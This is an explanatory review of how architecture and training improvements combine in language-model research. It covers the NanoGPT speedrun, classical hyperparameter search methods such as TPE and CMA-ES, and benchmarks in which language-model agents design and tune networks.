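Repeated runs of the same design differed by a standard deviation of 0.0036, so an average effect larger than about 0.004 is probably real. Sengupta's indirect estimate of the noise, made before running the second seed, was about six times too high. Going by that estimate, the benefit of extra normalization would have looked like chance.

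The largest interaction was between Muon and the hybrid layers, at 0.012 on Sengupta's scale, which is half of $I$. The benefit of the hybrid layers therefore fell from about 0.049 without Muon to 0.024 with it. Other pairs worked better together. For example, extra normalization lowered the loss by about 0.008 in networks without experts and by 0.031 in networks with them.

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, and the network with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds. But some of the overlap between changes is hard to see in averages over many combinations. The published effects imply that, with the first seed, the five changes alone lowered the baseline's loss by 0.088, 0.082, 0.075, 0.024 and 0.019. These reductions add up to 0.288, but all five changes together lowered the loss by 0.219, about three-quarters as much. The calculation depends heavily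 on a single baseline run, but the shortfall is about four times the standard error from noise.

Some of the experts' large gain may come from extra capacity rather than from the way the network routes tokens. Each token uses about as many weights as in the baseline, but the expert networks have 161 million weights in total, roughly three times as many. Similarly, part of Muon's effect may come from the separate learning rate it was given, and part of the hybrid layers' effect may come from their small convolutions and different treatment of word positions.

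### Why the gate stopped helping

The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 on the plain baseline but had no measurable effect on average across the 16 combinations. Part of the reason is that the gate added weights, so Sengupta narrowed the feed-forward layers from 1,408 to 1,240 units to keep the total about the same. On the baseline, the gate helped more than the narrowing hurt. In the combinations, the two effects roughly canceled out, perhaps because another change already provided the same benefit as the gate.

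The gate seems to lower the loss by about 0.010 without Muon and raise it by 0.013 with it, which suggests that the two interact, but these experiments can't confirm it. Every tested combination has an odd number of changes, so the presence or absence of any four determines whether the fifth is present. As a result, an interaction between the gate and Muon produces the same pattern in the data as a three-way interaction among normalization, experts and hybrid layers. Running more seeds can't separate these two explanations, but training some of the other 16 combinations could.

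Interactions between pairs of changes don't fully explain the result. Based on the measured pairs alone, the gate should have had almost no effect on the plain baseline, but it clearly helped there, so three or more changes probably interact. Nobody trained the network with all the changes except the gate, so it isn't clear whether the best network would do better without it.

Sengupta also found a bug in the code for a normalization step. It let the network use information from the next token, which made the loss very low but meaningless. Tests on smaller networks had missed the bug, and an automated search might have rewarded it.

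### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have been adding improvements one after another since 2024. The researcher Keller Jordan set up this public contest, in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A run succeeds when the validation loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls to 3.28.

Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation from 2025, lists three rules. Contestants may not change the training or validation text or use certain settings that are slow to compile. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, with less than a 1% chance of a false pass. A record that only makes the code faster doesn't need this test.

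The starting point was a replication of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million weights. It took 45 minutes. After nearly 100 records the time was down to 39.9 seconds, and in October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it to 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the start. The largest steps were:

| Date | Main changes | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
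| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary positions | 45 → 31.4 min | 1.4 |
| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 1.3 |
| October 2024 | Squared ReLU, normalization inside attention, new starting weights | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 1.5 |
| November 2024 | New skip connections, a cap on the outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 min | 1.3 |
| November 2024 | Faster attention code, much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.0 min | 1.4 |
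| 2026 | A bundle including a table of word sequences, lower-precision arithmetic and fewer layers | 67.6 → 39.9 s | 1.7 |
| October 2026 | Hints from a larger table of word sequences | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 6.0 |

Brunborg lists 74 improvements between January 2025 and the 2026 bundle, and half of them cut the time by 1% or less. All 74 together cut it from 214 seconds to 68, a 3.2-fold gain. Contestants measure each gain on top of all the earlier ones, so the listed gains necessarily combine to give the total. The list doesn't show how much each change would have gained alone or how many attempts failed.

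Few of the gains required a new idea. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026, by which point the total speedup was 31-fold. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted methods 3.0, and methods invented for the speedrun 1.6. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as tuning a setting or upgrading a library, accounted for a factor of about 21. The analyst made these ratings by judgment, with help from an AI coding tool. AI agents have also entered the contest, and Prime Intellect found them very good at combining known methods but weak at new ideas.

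### Changes that contestants later undid

Some improvements stopped helping as the rest of the design changed. A language model has one table that converts tokens into lists of numbers and another that converts its output back into predictions. In November 2024, contestants gave the two tables separate weights, which cut training time by 10%. More than a year later, after other changes to the design, making the tables share weights again cut it by 2.5%. Soon afterwards, a new record cut the time by another 2.4%. In that version, the tables shared weights for the first two-thirds of training and were then separated, but the prediction task was changed too.

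In another case, contestants gained 0.7% by adding a complicated set of connections between layers. Four records later, they replaced those connections with something simpler and gained 0.8%.

The best setting for one part therefore depends on the others, as in the NK model. A search that fixed each choice permanently would have kept both outdated settings. Contestants avoided this by revisiting old choices, which takes more trials than changing each part once.

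Large steps can also build on small ones. Brunborg's program scans 37 billion tokens of text and records which tokens most often follow each short sequence. It gives these to the network as hints, and the network learns how much weight to give them. On some famous passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the hints lowered the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. The resulting sixfold speedup is larger than the combined speedup from all the records since January 2025. Two earlier records had used simpler tables based on word sequences. The first, which covered only pairs of tokens, cut the time by 5.3%, so hill-climbing had already produced some evidence that this direction was promising.

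METR (2026) estimates that by mid-2026, each further 1% cut in the time took very roughly $2,500 of human labor. If that cost stayed constant, halving the time would take about 69 such cuts and $170,000. The cost per cut could rise as contestants use up the easier ideas, or fall suddenly after a discovery like the hints.

### How much of the recipe works in larger networks

A second speedrun uses a network with 350 million weights, almost three times as many as the first. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the recipe from the smaller contest and cut the time from the baseline's 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup. The smaller contest had reached a 15-fold speedup by then, so most of the gain carried over. Low-precision arithmetic in the output layer did not, and a contestant later removed it from the larger network.

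The gains were smaller in a network with 1.5 billion weights. The October 2024 recipe matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, for $233, whereas an existing baseline needed $576. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, while the small network was already training at least 3.4 times as fast as its own baseline. The comparison is rough because one figure measures cost and the other measures speed.

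Andrej Karpathy, whose replication set the original 45-minute mark, later used many of the speedrun's changes in nanochat, a project for training a complete chatbot cheaply. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations after about three hours of training that cost $73.

Muon has spread furthest. METR notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it, and Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many weights as the speedrun's network. Researchers still disagree about how much of Muon's advantage remains at such sizes, but a method found in a contest on a tiny network does work on much larger ones.

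Other parts of the recipe probably won't transfer to large models. Jordan doubts that capping the network's outputs will help at scale. Brunborg's hints may also help large models less, because they give a briefly trained network access to text it has no time to learn from, and large models already train on far more text.

The contest rewards fast code as well as better design. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for 16 changes made in 2025, which total 19 seconds from machine learning and 9 from engineering. METR cites two analyses of progress since the original GPT-2, and both found that training efficiency per FLOP rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That measure leaves out such engineering gains, and it rose far more slowly than the speedrun record fell.

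### Earlier combinations in games and vision

Reinforcement learning has a well-known example of improvements adding up. By 2017, researchers had published several separate improvements to DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six of them and reached a median score of 223% of human performance under one testing procedure and 153% under another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the success to the improvements fixing different weaknesses.

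The Rainbow paper then tested the system with one component removed at a time. The two components that mattered most were replaying the most informative past experiences more often and learning from rewards several steps ahead. The full system beat the versions lacking one or the other in 53 of 57 games. Another component made no difference for the first 40 million frames of play but helped later, so a short test would have missed its benefit.

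Separate improvements don't always add up. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that combined several improvements did no better in one setup than versions with one of them reverted. In a second setup, the full combination did best.

In computer vision, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) started with a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, a popular attention-based image network, without adding attention. Newer training techniques alone improved the ResNet considerably. The final design, ConvNeXt, outperformed the Swin Transformer at similar compute. Many improvements that researchers had found in one family of networks therefore also worked in another. The team reported its gains in sequence, so the gain attributed to each change might have been different in another order.

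### What stacking means for the search

If gains stack, many people can search at the same time and pool their results. Suppose ten teams each find a 1.1-fold gain. If the gains multiply fully, the combined gain is 2.6-fold. If they overlap completely, it is still 1.1-fold, the same as one team's gain.

The measurements fall between these extremes. Sengupta's five changes kept about three-quarters of their separate gains when combined. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold, so about two-thirds of the predicted gain survived on a logarithmic scale. With that much overlap, the ten teams would together gain 1.9- to 2.0-fold.

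A search also has to try fewer designs when improvements add up. If the gains from twenty optional changes add up and noise is negligible, 21 trials are enough to find the best combination, as in the easy version of the 60-choice example. If any pair of changes can interact but larger groups don't, there are also 190 pairwise effects to measure, and 211 well-chosen trials are enough. Measuring three-way effects, which Sengupta's gate result points to, would take up to 1,140 more trials.

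## Language-model agents tested against classical search methods

People found most of the speedrun's improvements by hill-climbing, and an agent can now do the same. An agent is a language model that proposes changes, edits code, runs experiments and acts on the results. In 2026, several groups compared agents with classical search methods, which treat a design as a list of settings and use no knowledge of neural networks. Classical methods did better when both had to choose from a fixed list of settings. In a later comparison, agents that could rewrite the code did far better.

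### An agent that experiments overnight

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small public project with three main files. The first prepares the text and measures the loss, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the user's instructions in plain English.

The agent edits the training file, trains the network for five minutes on one GPU, and checks the validation loss. It keeps the edit if the loss fell and otherwise discards it. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The loss is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the network's predictions. Unlike loss per token, this measure stays comparable when the vocabulary changes.

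The time limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes. But it favors designs that learn quickly on that particular chip, which may not be the best for a longer run.

Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that in Karpathy's own two-day run, an agent ran 700 experiments on a 630-line training program and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a somewhat larger network train 11% faster, or about half a percent per change. Only one experiment in 35 helped, but each took minutes and needed no human attention.

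Critics replied that automated design tools had run such loops for years. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

### Nine methods on a fixed list of settings

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the agent against older methods on Karpathy's program, which trains a network with about 50 million weights. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the code, including the network's depth, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the attention pattern. Each of the nine methods tested got 24 hours of training time and ran with three random seeds. Eight could only choose values for these hyperparameters, while the ninth let a language model rewrite the training file.

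The best classical method was the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE. It works as follows:

1. Try some random designs.
2. Split all the designs tried so far into a small group with the best scores and a large group with the rest.
3. Estimate how densely each group covers every region of the design space. Call these densities $\ell(x)$ for the good group and $g(x)$ for the rest.
4. Draw several candidates from the good group's density, train the one with the highest $\ell(x)/g(x)$, and return to step 2.

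TPE therefore moves toward settings that are common among good designs and rare among bad ones.

CMA-ES, another classical method, draws its designs from a bell-shaped cloud:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

Here $\mu$ is the center of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ its shape. After each batch of trials, CMA-ES moves the center toward the best designs and stretches the cloud in the directions where it found them. For example, if deeper networks do well only with lower learning rates, the cloud tilts so that deeper new designs also tend to have lower learning rates. The cloud grows while the search keeps moving in one direction and shrinks when the search stays around one spot.

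In the table, Qwen is an open language model with 27 billion weights, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models at the time. All the searches started from Karpathy's settings, which gave a loss of about 0.991.

| Method | Best loss (bits per byte) | Standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
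| Qwen editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| SMAC, a third classical method | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with help from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

TPE lowered the loss nearly four times as much as random search did. Random sampling had nearly matched the search algorithms in Li and Talwalkar's 2019 comparisons, but most of the designs in those search spaces were good. In this test, the starting point was already well tuned and most random designs crashed, so learning from earlier trials helped much more.

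TPE effectively tied with Opus 4.6 editing the code. Their results differed by 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error with three runs each. The success of code editing depended heavily on the model, and a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion weights made no progress from the starting point.

### The role of memory failures

A trial crashes if its network needs more memory than the GPU has. TPE and CMA-ES learned which regions of the design space to avoid. Two methods that used Qwen to predict scores did not, although Qwen had access to the earlier failures in at least one of them. These two methods crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search.

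Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding such failures mattered more than trying a wide variety of designs. Their results only partly support this. Crashes took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full training runs, compared with about 280 for TPE. SMAC crashed in 36% of its trials and still performed nearly as well as TPE. Qwen hardly ever crashed when choosing the 14 settings, but only because it kept proposing small variations on the starting design, and it performed worse than random search.

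### Combining a language model with a classical method

The best result came from a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur. CMA-ES proposes a design for every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model is given that proposal, the current mean $\mu$, step size $\sigma$ and covariance matrix $C$, and the results of recent trials, and it can replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES then learns from the results of all trials, including those that used the language model's designs.

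In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and attention over the whole passage in every layer. The language model produced the best design so far by changing the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switching to short-range attention, which needs less memory.

The hybrid reached a loss of 0.9766 even with the 0.8-billion-weight Qwen. But when the larger Qwen proposed 80% of the designs instead of 30%, the loss rose to 0.9902, close to the starting point. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid's lead over TPE is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real.

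### Nine objectives and open code

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) used the same training program for a broader comparison. Each search had to minimize one of nine quantities other than the loss, such as the number of weights or the training time, while keeping the loss below 1.05 bits per byte, a limit slightly above the starting program's loss. Each search could run 100 experiments, counting failed ones, of up to ten minutes each.

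They tested six agent systems, each with Claude Opus 5 and with GPT-6 Astra, and also ran TPE on a predefined list of settings. Some of the agent systems are elaborate, such as AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, and GEAR, which evolves a population of programs.

Sequential Search, which Chen and colleagues built as a simple baseline, is hill-climbing on the chosen quantity, except that it also allows a few attempts to improve the loss while that quantity stays the same. The language model reads the code and the record of past experiments, including failures, before proposing each step, whereas the hill-climbers in the NK model pick their steps blindly.

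| Quantity to minimize | Starting program | TPE | Sequential Search, Opus 5 | Sequential Search, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 224 |
| Optimizer updates | 761 | 753 | 295 | 350 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 330 |
| Training compute per token (million FLOPs) | 239 | 100 | 57 | 75 |
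| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Memory per user request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 | 362 |
| Time to write 512 tokens (ms) | 465 | 231 | 99 | 72 |
| The same after a long prompt (ms) | 642 | 295 | 61 | 116 |

Sequential Search beat TPE on all nine objectives with both models. Chen and colleagues combined the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, with an average of 1,500. With Opus 5, AutoScientists came first at 1,729, Sequential Search second at 1,688, and TPE last at 1,039. With GPT-6 Astra, GEAR came first at 1,835 and Sequential Search second at 1,702.

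The exact ranking of the agent systems is uncertain because each ran only one search per objective and model. AutoScientists dropped from first place with Opus 5 to fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra, where it used an average of only 30 of its 100 experiments, while Sequential Search used all 100. With Opus 5, four systems cut training time to the same 270 seconds, but they needed 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments to do it.

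### Why the two comparisons disagree

TPE roughly tied with the best code-editing agent in March but came last in October. The most likely reason is that it could only change settings on a list. It did fairly well at reducing the number of weights and the compute per token, which depend directly on settings such as depth and width. But it reduced training tokens by only 3% and optimizer updates by only 1%, while Sequential Search with Opus 5 cut both by about 60%.

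One discovery in the arena shows what the list leaves out. An ordinary Transformer has separate weights for each layer. To save weights, an agent stored a single layer and applied it eight times, with two learned numbers for each pass $i$:

$$u = h + \alpha_i\,\mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = u + \beta_i\,\mathrm{MLP}(u)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents a token, Attn is the attention step and MLP is the feed-forward network. The numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ set how strongly the same layer acts on each pass. Tuning depth, batch size or learning rate cannot produce this design.

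The objectives differed too. Karpathy had already tuned the program for low loss, which left little room to improve it. Nobody had tuned it for small size or low memory use, so a structural change could bring a large gain. The repeated layer resembles the Universal Transformer, which did badly in Google's replication test. That test aimed for low loss, whereas the goal here was to use as few weights as possible.

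The language models were also newer in the second comparison, and TPE had 100 trials instead of about 300. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A useful test would be to let Opus 5 edit the code with the original goal and 24 hours of training.

Neither comparison included random changes to the code, most of which would presumably break the program. An agent's ability to propose sensible edits is therefore a large advantage in itself. Much of that ability comes from published research. Chen and colleagues list 32 findings from the searches and note that many closely resemble existing methods, although the details often differ. The results therefore show that a search through open-ended code can make steady progress when the agent already knows the field. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to find ideas that nobody has had.

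### Whether the discoveries hold up in longer runs

Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. One of them reached a loss in 30 minutes that took the starting program 48 minutes and 1.8 times as many tokens. But after an hour, all six had a higher loss than the starting program. The agents had tuned the programs for short runs, so at least two had lowered their learning rates to almost nothing within 27 minutes.

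The ideas transferred better than the finished programs. In a new search, an agent received a library of ideas from all the earlier searches and tried to minimize the loss of a network trained for an hour. With the same number of weights, the best design reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program. At equal compute, it lowered the training loss from 2.617 to 2.544. There was no matching search without the library, so some of this gain might have come from the agent's own ideas.

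This search looks like hill-climbing. None of the 56 working designs in the first round beat the starting program, but 44 of 56 did in the second round and all 25 did in the sixth. Once the agent had found better designs, most variations on them also beat the starting program.

The effects of the ideas were not simply additive, however. Using the same feed-forward network twice in each layer raised the loss to 0.9349, while replacing it with two separate networks of half the width gave the best design. The two best designs differed in loss by only 0.000008, far too little to say which is better.

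### Whether agents change the method or only the settings

If agents gain most from rewriting code, it matters whether they make real changes to a method or mostly adjust its settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, using a quick test to check its progress. The researchers then ran the resulting code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with a test the agent could not run. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

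The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and 124 of them scored below the original algorithm. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores may understate the agents' ability, because a perfect result is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty.

A separate language model classified 263 of the submissions by what they changed. In 141 of them, the agent changed only things like training length, learning rate or which saved copy of the network to use. The other 122 changed how the network learns, for example through a new loss function or different training data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The stronger systems made this second kind of change more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

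Some of the deeper changes greatly improved performance. In one puzzle task, the original algorithm used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles with known best moves and trained the network to imitate those moves, after which it solved all of the test puzzles. Agents with the most reasoning effort changed the learning method in 64% of submissions, compared with 8% for those with the least.

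Agents that can choose between architectures don't always design much that is new. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which two agents ran over 27 days. The agents could choose one of six pretrained networks to process the images, one of five designs to combine the frames, and various training settings. In the 838 experiments suitable for this analysis, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the settings explained the other 6%.

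But the agents had tried some architectures far more often than others. With ten experiments for each, the share of the variation explained by architecture dropped to 50%. Most of that 50% came from the choice of pretrained network. Among experiments that used the best pretrained network, the choice of how to combine the frames explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents' most valuable decision was therefore to pick one of six existing networks. Random search would have a 95% chance of trying that network within 17 draws.

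Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the best average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.985 for the agents and 0.965 for random search. This comparison favors the agents because it counts only experiments run after people had fixed several bugs. By then the agents had seen thousands of results and found the best pretrained network. The scores are also hard to interpret because Li gives 0.9245, lower than both, for the best design of the whole project.

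### Letting a model define the design space

A language model can also set up a search for a classical method to run. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, an agent first tries up to 160 complete networks and picks the best. It then divides that network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A standard algorithm, usually evolutionary search, looks for the best combination in up to 160 more trials.

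The full process, in which classical search followed the agent, beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks. The agent's network had already beaten them on 10 before any classical search. Across ten repetitions on six of the tasks, classical search significantly improved the agent's network on three. On some tasks, switching to classical search worked better than letting the agent keep proposing networks, because the agent's progress had leveled off.

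The quality of the design space mattered more than the search algorithm. On CIFARTile, an image task, 160 random designs from the agent's space led to an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 from einspace, a much more general space that people had built from basic operations, led to 69.1%. On predicting the results of chess games from board positions, the errors were 33.5% for the agent's space and 38.5% for einspace. Part of the gap comes from the agent's better training recipe.

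Most of the agent's progress came from changing the architecture. When the agent could tune only the training recipe of its first network for CIFARTile, the error fell from 69.6% to 57.2%. When it could change the architecture too, the error fell to 11.2%.

The classical search can only find designs that the agent has put into the search space. In a fluid-flow task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's alternatives for the most important layers were all variations on the same operation, and the search found nothing better than the original network. When Claude Opus 4.6 included a different kind of operation for those layers, the search selected it and improved the network.

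## Records of long automated design programmes

Comparisons of search methods mostly report the final result of each search. A complete log of one long search also shows when the gains came, how many ideas failed and what the agent did when it got stuck. It can't show what a second attempt would have found, because each experiment built on the results of earlier ones. If an early idea had failed by bad luck, the agent might have pursued different designs.

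Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, analyzed the log of a programme in which they had one agent design an image network over about ten weeks. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments one after another, changing a single thing in each, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The network was an unusual Vision Transformer in which attention could combine different features of the image but not different positions, so most published recipes didn't apply.

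### When the gains came

| Stage | Experiments | Share that helped | Total gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, basic structure | 1–6 | 67% | 22.8 |
| CIFAR-10, training settings and layout | 7–13 | 71% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, plateau | 14–42 | 21% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | 43–67 | 38% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 32 more | 32% | – |
| ImageNet | 18 more | 11% | 0.3 |

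The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 96.59%. Its first experiment accounted for 80% of that gain by filling an obvious gap in a weak starting design. It gave each attention block a feed-forward network, which ordinary Transformers have always had.

Measuring progress in percentage points makes the later experiments look less valuable than they were. The first experiment cut the error rate from 30.3% to 8.9%, a factor of 3.4, and the later ones together cut it to 3.4%, a further factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first experiment contributed 56% of the progress.

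The plateau lasted 29 experiments. It ended when Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to research papers, encouraged it to change the code, and asked it to base its ideas on published work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Because they did all three at once, the log doesn't show the effect of each. The success rate rose only to about 36%, the average for the first 42 experiments.

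Some lessons from small networks were also wrong for larger ones. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points with the larger network on CIFAR-100. The agent rechecked such settings only after a person told it to.

### Why keep-or-revert is hill-climbing

After each experiment, the agent kept the change if accuracy improved and otherwise reverted it. As Safdar and Saadeldin point out, this rule makes any agent a hill-climber. A more capable agent will choose better changes to test, but it still can't accept a temporary loss, return to an older design, or combine two changes that help only together. It would stop at 111 in the three-part NK example, because the instructions allowed only one change per experiment.

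The agent's habits may have made this worse. During the ImageNet stage, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the current design. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only cautious ones for several turns. Safdar and Saadeldin think the workflow mattered more than these habits, but they ran the agent under only one rule.

Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, compared different rules directly. Their system keeps every design in a family tree, including the failures. It scores each branch by the average of its best results:

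$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{[i]}$$

Here $x_{[1]}, x_{[2]}, \ldots$ are the scores of design $s$ and all its descendants, from best to worst, and $k$ is a fixed fraction of their number. For each new trial, the search starts at the root of the tree and follows the highest-valued branches until it reaches a design with room for another descendant. A language model then proposes a change to that design. If a branch keeps producing low-scoring designs, its value falls and the search can return to an older branch.

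The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for this rule and three alternatives. Each run tried 100 designs.

| Rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the branch with the best top results | 97.39 | 97.26 | 97.11 | 97.25 |
| Always continue from the best new design | 96.34 | 96.92 | 97.06 | 96.77 |
| Generate every design from scratch | 96.94 | 96.59 | 96.60 | 96.71 |
| Follow the branch with the best average | 96.81 | 95.66 | 96.49 | 96.32 |

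All three EvoTreeNAD runs beat all nine others. If the four rules were equally good, there would be a 1 in 220 chance of this happening. Greedy search, which always continued from the best new design, was barely better than asking the model for a fresh design each time. Returning to older branches therefore seems useful, but only with a good rule for choosing among them, since following the best average gave the worst results.

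In longer searches of up to 300 designs, EvoTreeNAD found networks with errors of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100. ProxylessNAS, a gradient-based search from 2019, had already reached 2.08% on CIFAR-10. The difference is three of the 10,000 test images, less than the variation between training seeds. EvoTreeNAD searched without a design space prepared by experts, though its language model's training data presumably included many expert designs.

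### A team that learned from a failed step

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used sixteen agents instead of one. All ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or streaming algorithms. They tried to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear model. A formula decided which agent would propose the next experiment:

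$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

The first term, $\bar{r}_i$, is agent $i$'s average reward for improving on the team's best design. The second term is large when $N_i$, the agent's count of turns, is small, and $c$ sets the term's weight. Recent turns count more in both $\bar{r}_i$ and $N_i$.

In 80 rounds, the team trained 63 designs, each with about 150 million weights. The best came in round 68. It adds a second, simpler memory that makes the same contribution whatever the network is looking up. Four agents developed the design in turn. One version updated the main memory first, which improved the prediction of text but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. After seeing that result, another agent reversed the order, which produced the best design.

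Without the profiles, the best design came in round 22 and had about half the winner's combined score. Removing the agents' private notes had a similar effect. Each version ran only once, so luck could explain some of the difference.

The winning design also did better than Gated DeltaNet-2 in networks with 1.3 billion weights, at equal compute. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 16.05 to 15.74, and average accuracy on common-sense tasks rose from 52.7% to 54.5%. An older design had already reached 53.9% on those tasks. On synthetic retrieval tasks, the advantage shrank from 4.0 points in the small networks to 0.4 in the large ones.

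### ASI-Arch and the claim of steady discovery

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer search and makes a stronger claim. Its system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments over about 20,000 GPU-hours. Language models proposed designs, wrote the code and analyzed the results, using notes on about 100 research papers. The baseline was DeltaNet, which uses the same correction rule as Gated DeltaNet but doesn't scale down the old memory.

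The search narrowed the field in stages:

1. It trained all the designs with about 20 million weights on 1 billion tokens, and 1,350 of them passed the filters, which included beating DeltaNet.
2. It retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights, and 105 succeeded again.
3. It trained five of those with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

An earlier version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, counted 106 successful designs and claimed the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself", because the number of successful designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. Random search would also produce a straight line if a constant share of its designs beat a fixed baseline, so the line shows that DeltaNet could still be beaten, but not that each new discovery improved on the last. The average loss and benchmark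 scores of the 50 best designs kept improving during the search, which is better evidence of progress.

The team called the 105 designs state of the art. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same number of experiments and designs but makes the more modest claim that the designs surpassed the DeltaNet baseline.

The gains were small. The best design averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet on 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2 averaged 0.34 points more. The best design gained 1.5 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the six new ones. One online commenter on the paper suspected that the winners were just lucky. The baselines' scores make this plausible, since Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one test of yes-or-no questions, enough to change a 14-benchmark average by almost half a point. In Allen-Zhu's experiments at the same size, differences between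 designs were mostly smaller than differences between random seeds, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

The designs in the comparison also trained on the same amount of text, but not with the same compute. The five finalists trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42–99% more memory.

Xu and colleagues later checked whether the search was repeatable. Two shorter runs with another language model made nearly the same progress over 120 results. With 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch lowered the small networks' loss from DeltaNet's 4.39 to 4.10, while OpenEvolve, a general evolutionary system, reached 4.35. So the search seems to find real improvements in small networks, but it is less clear how much they help in larger ones.

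### Agents and people on the same tasks

The NanoGPT speedrun has a long public record of human work, so it can be used to compare agents with people. METR cautions that reports of agents' contributions to such contests favor successes, so it proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares what agents and people achieve for the same money. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents' horizons on the speedrun were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort. METR had not tested the newest models.

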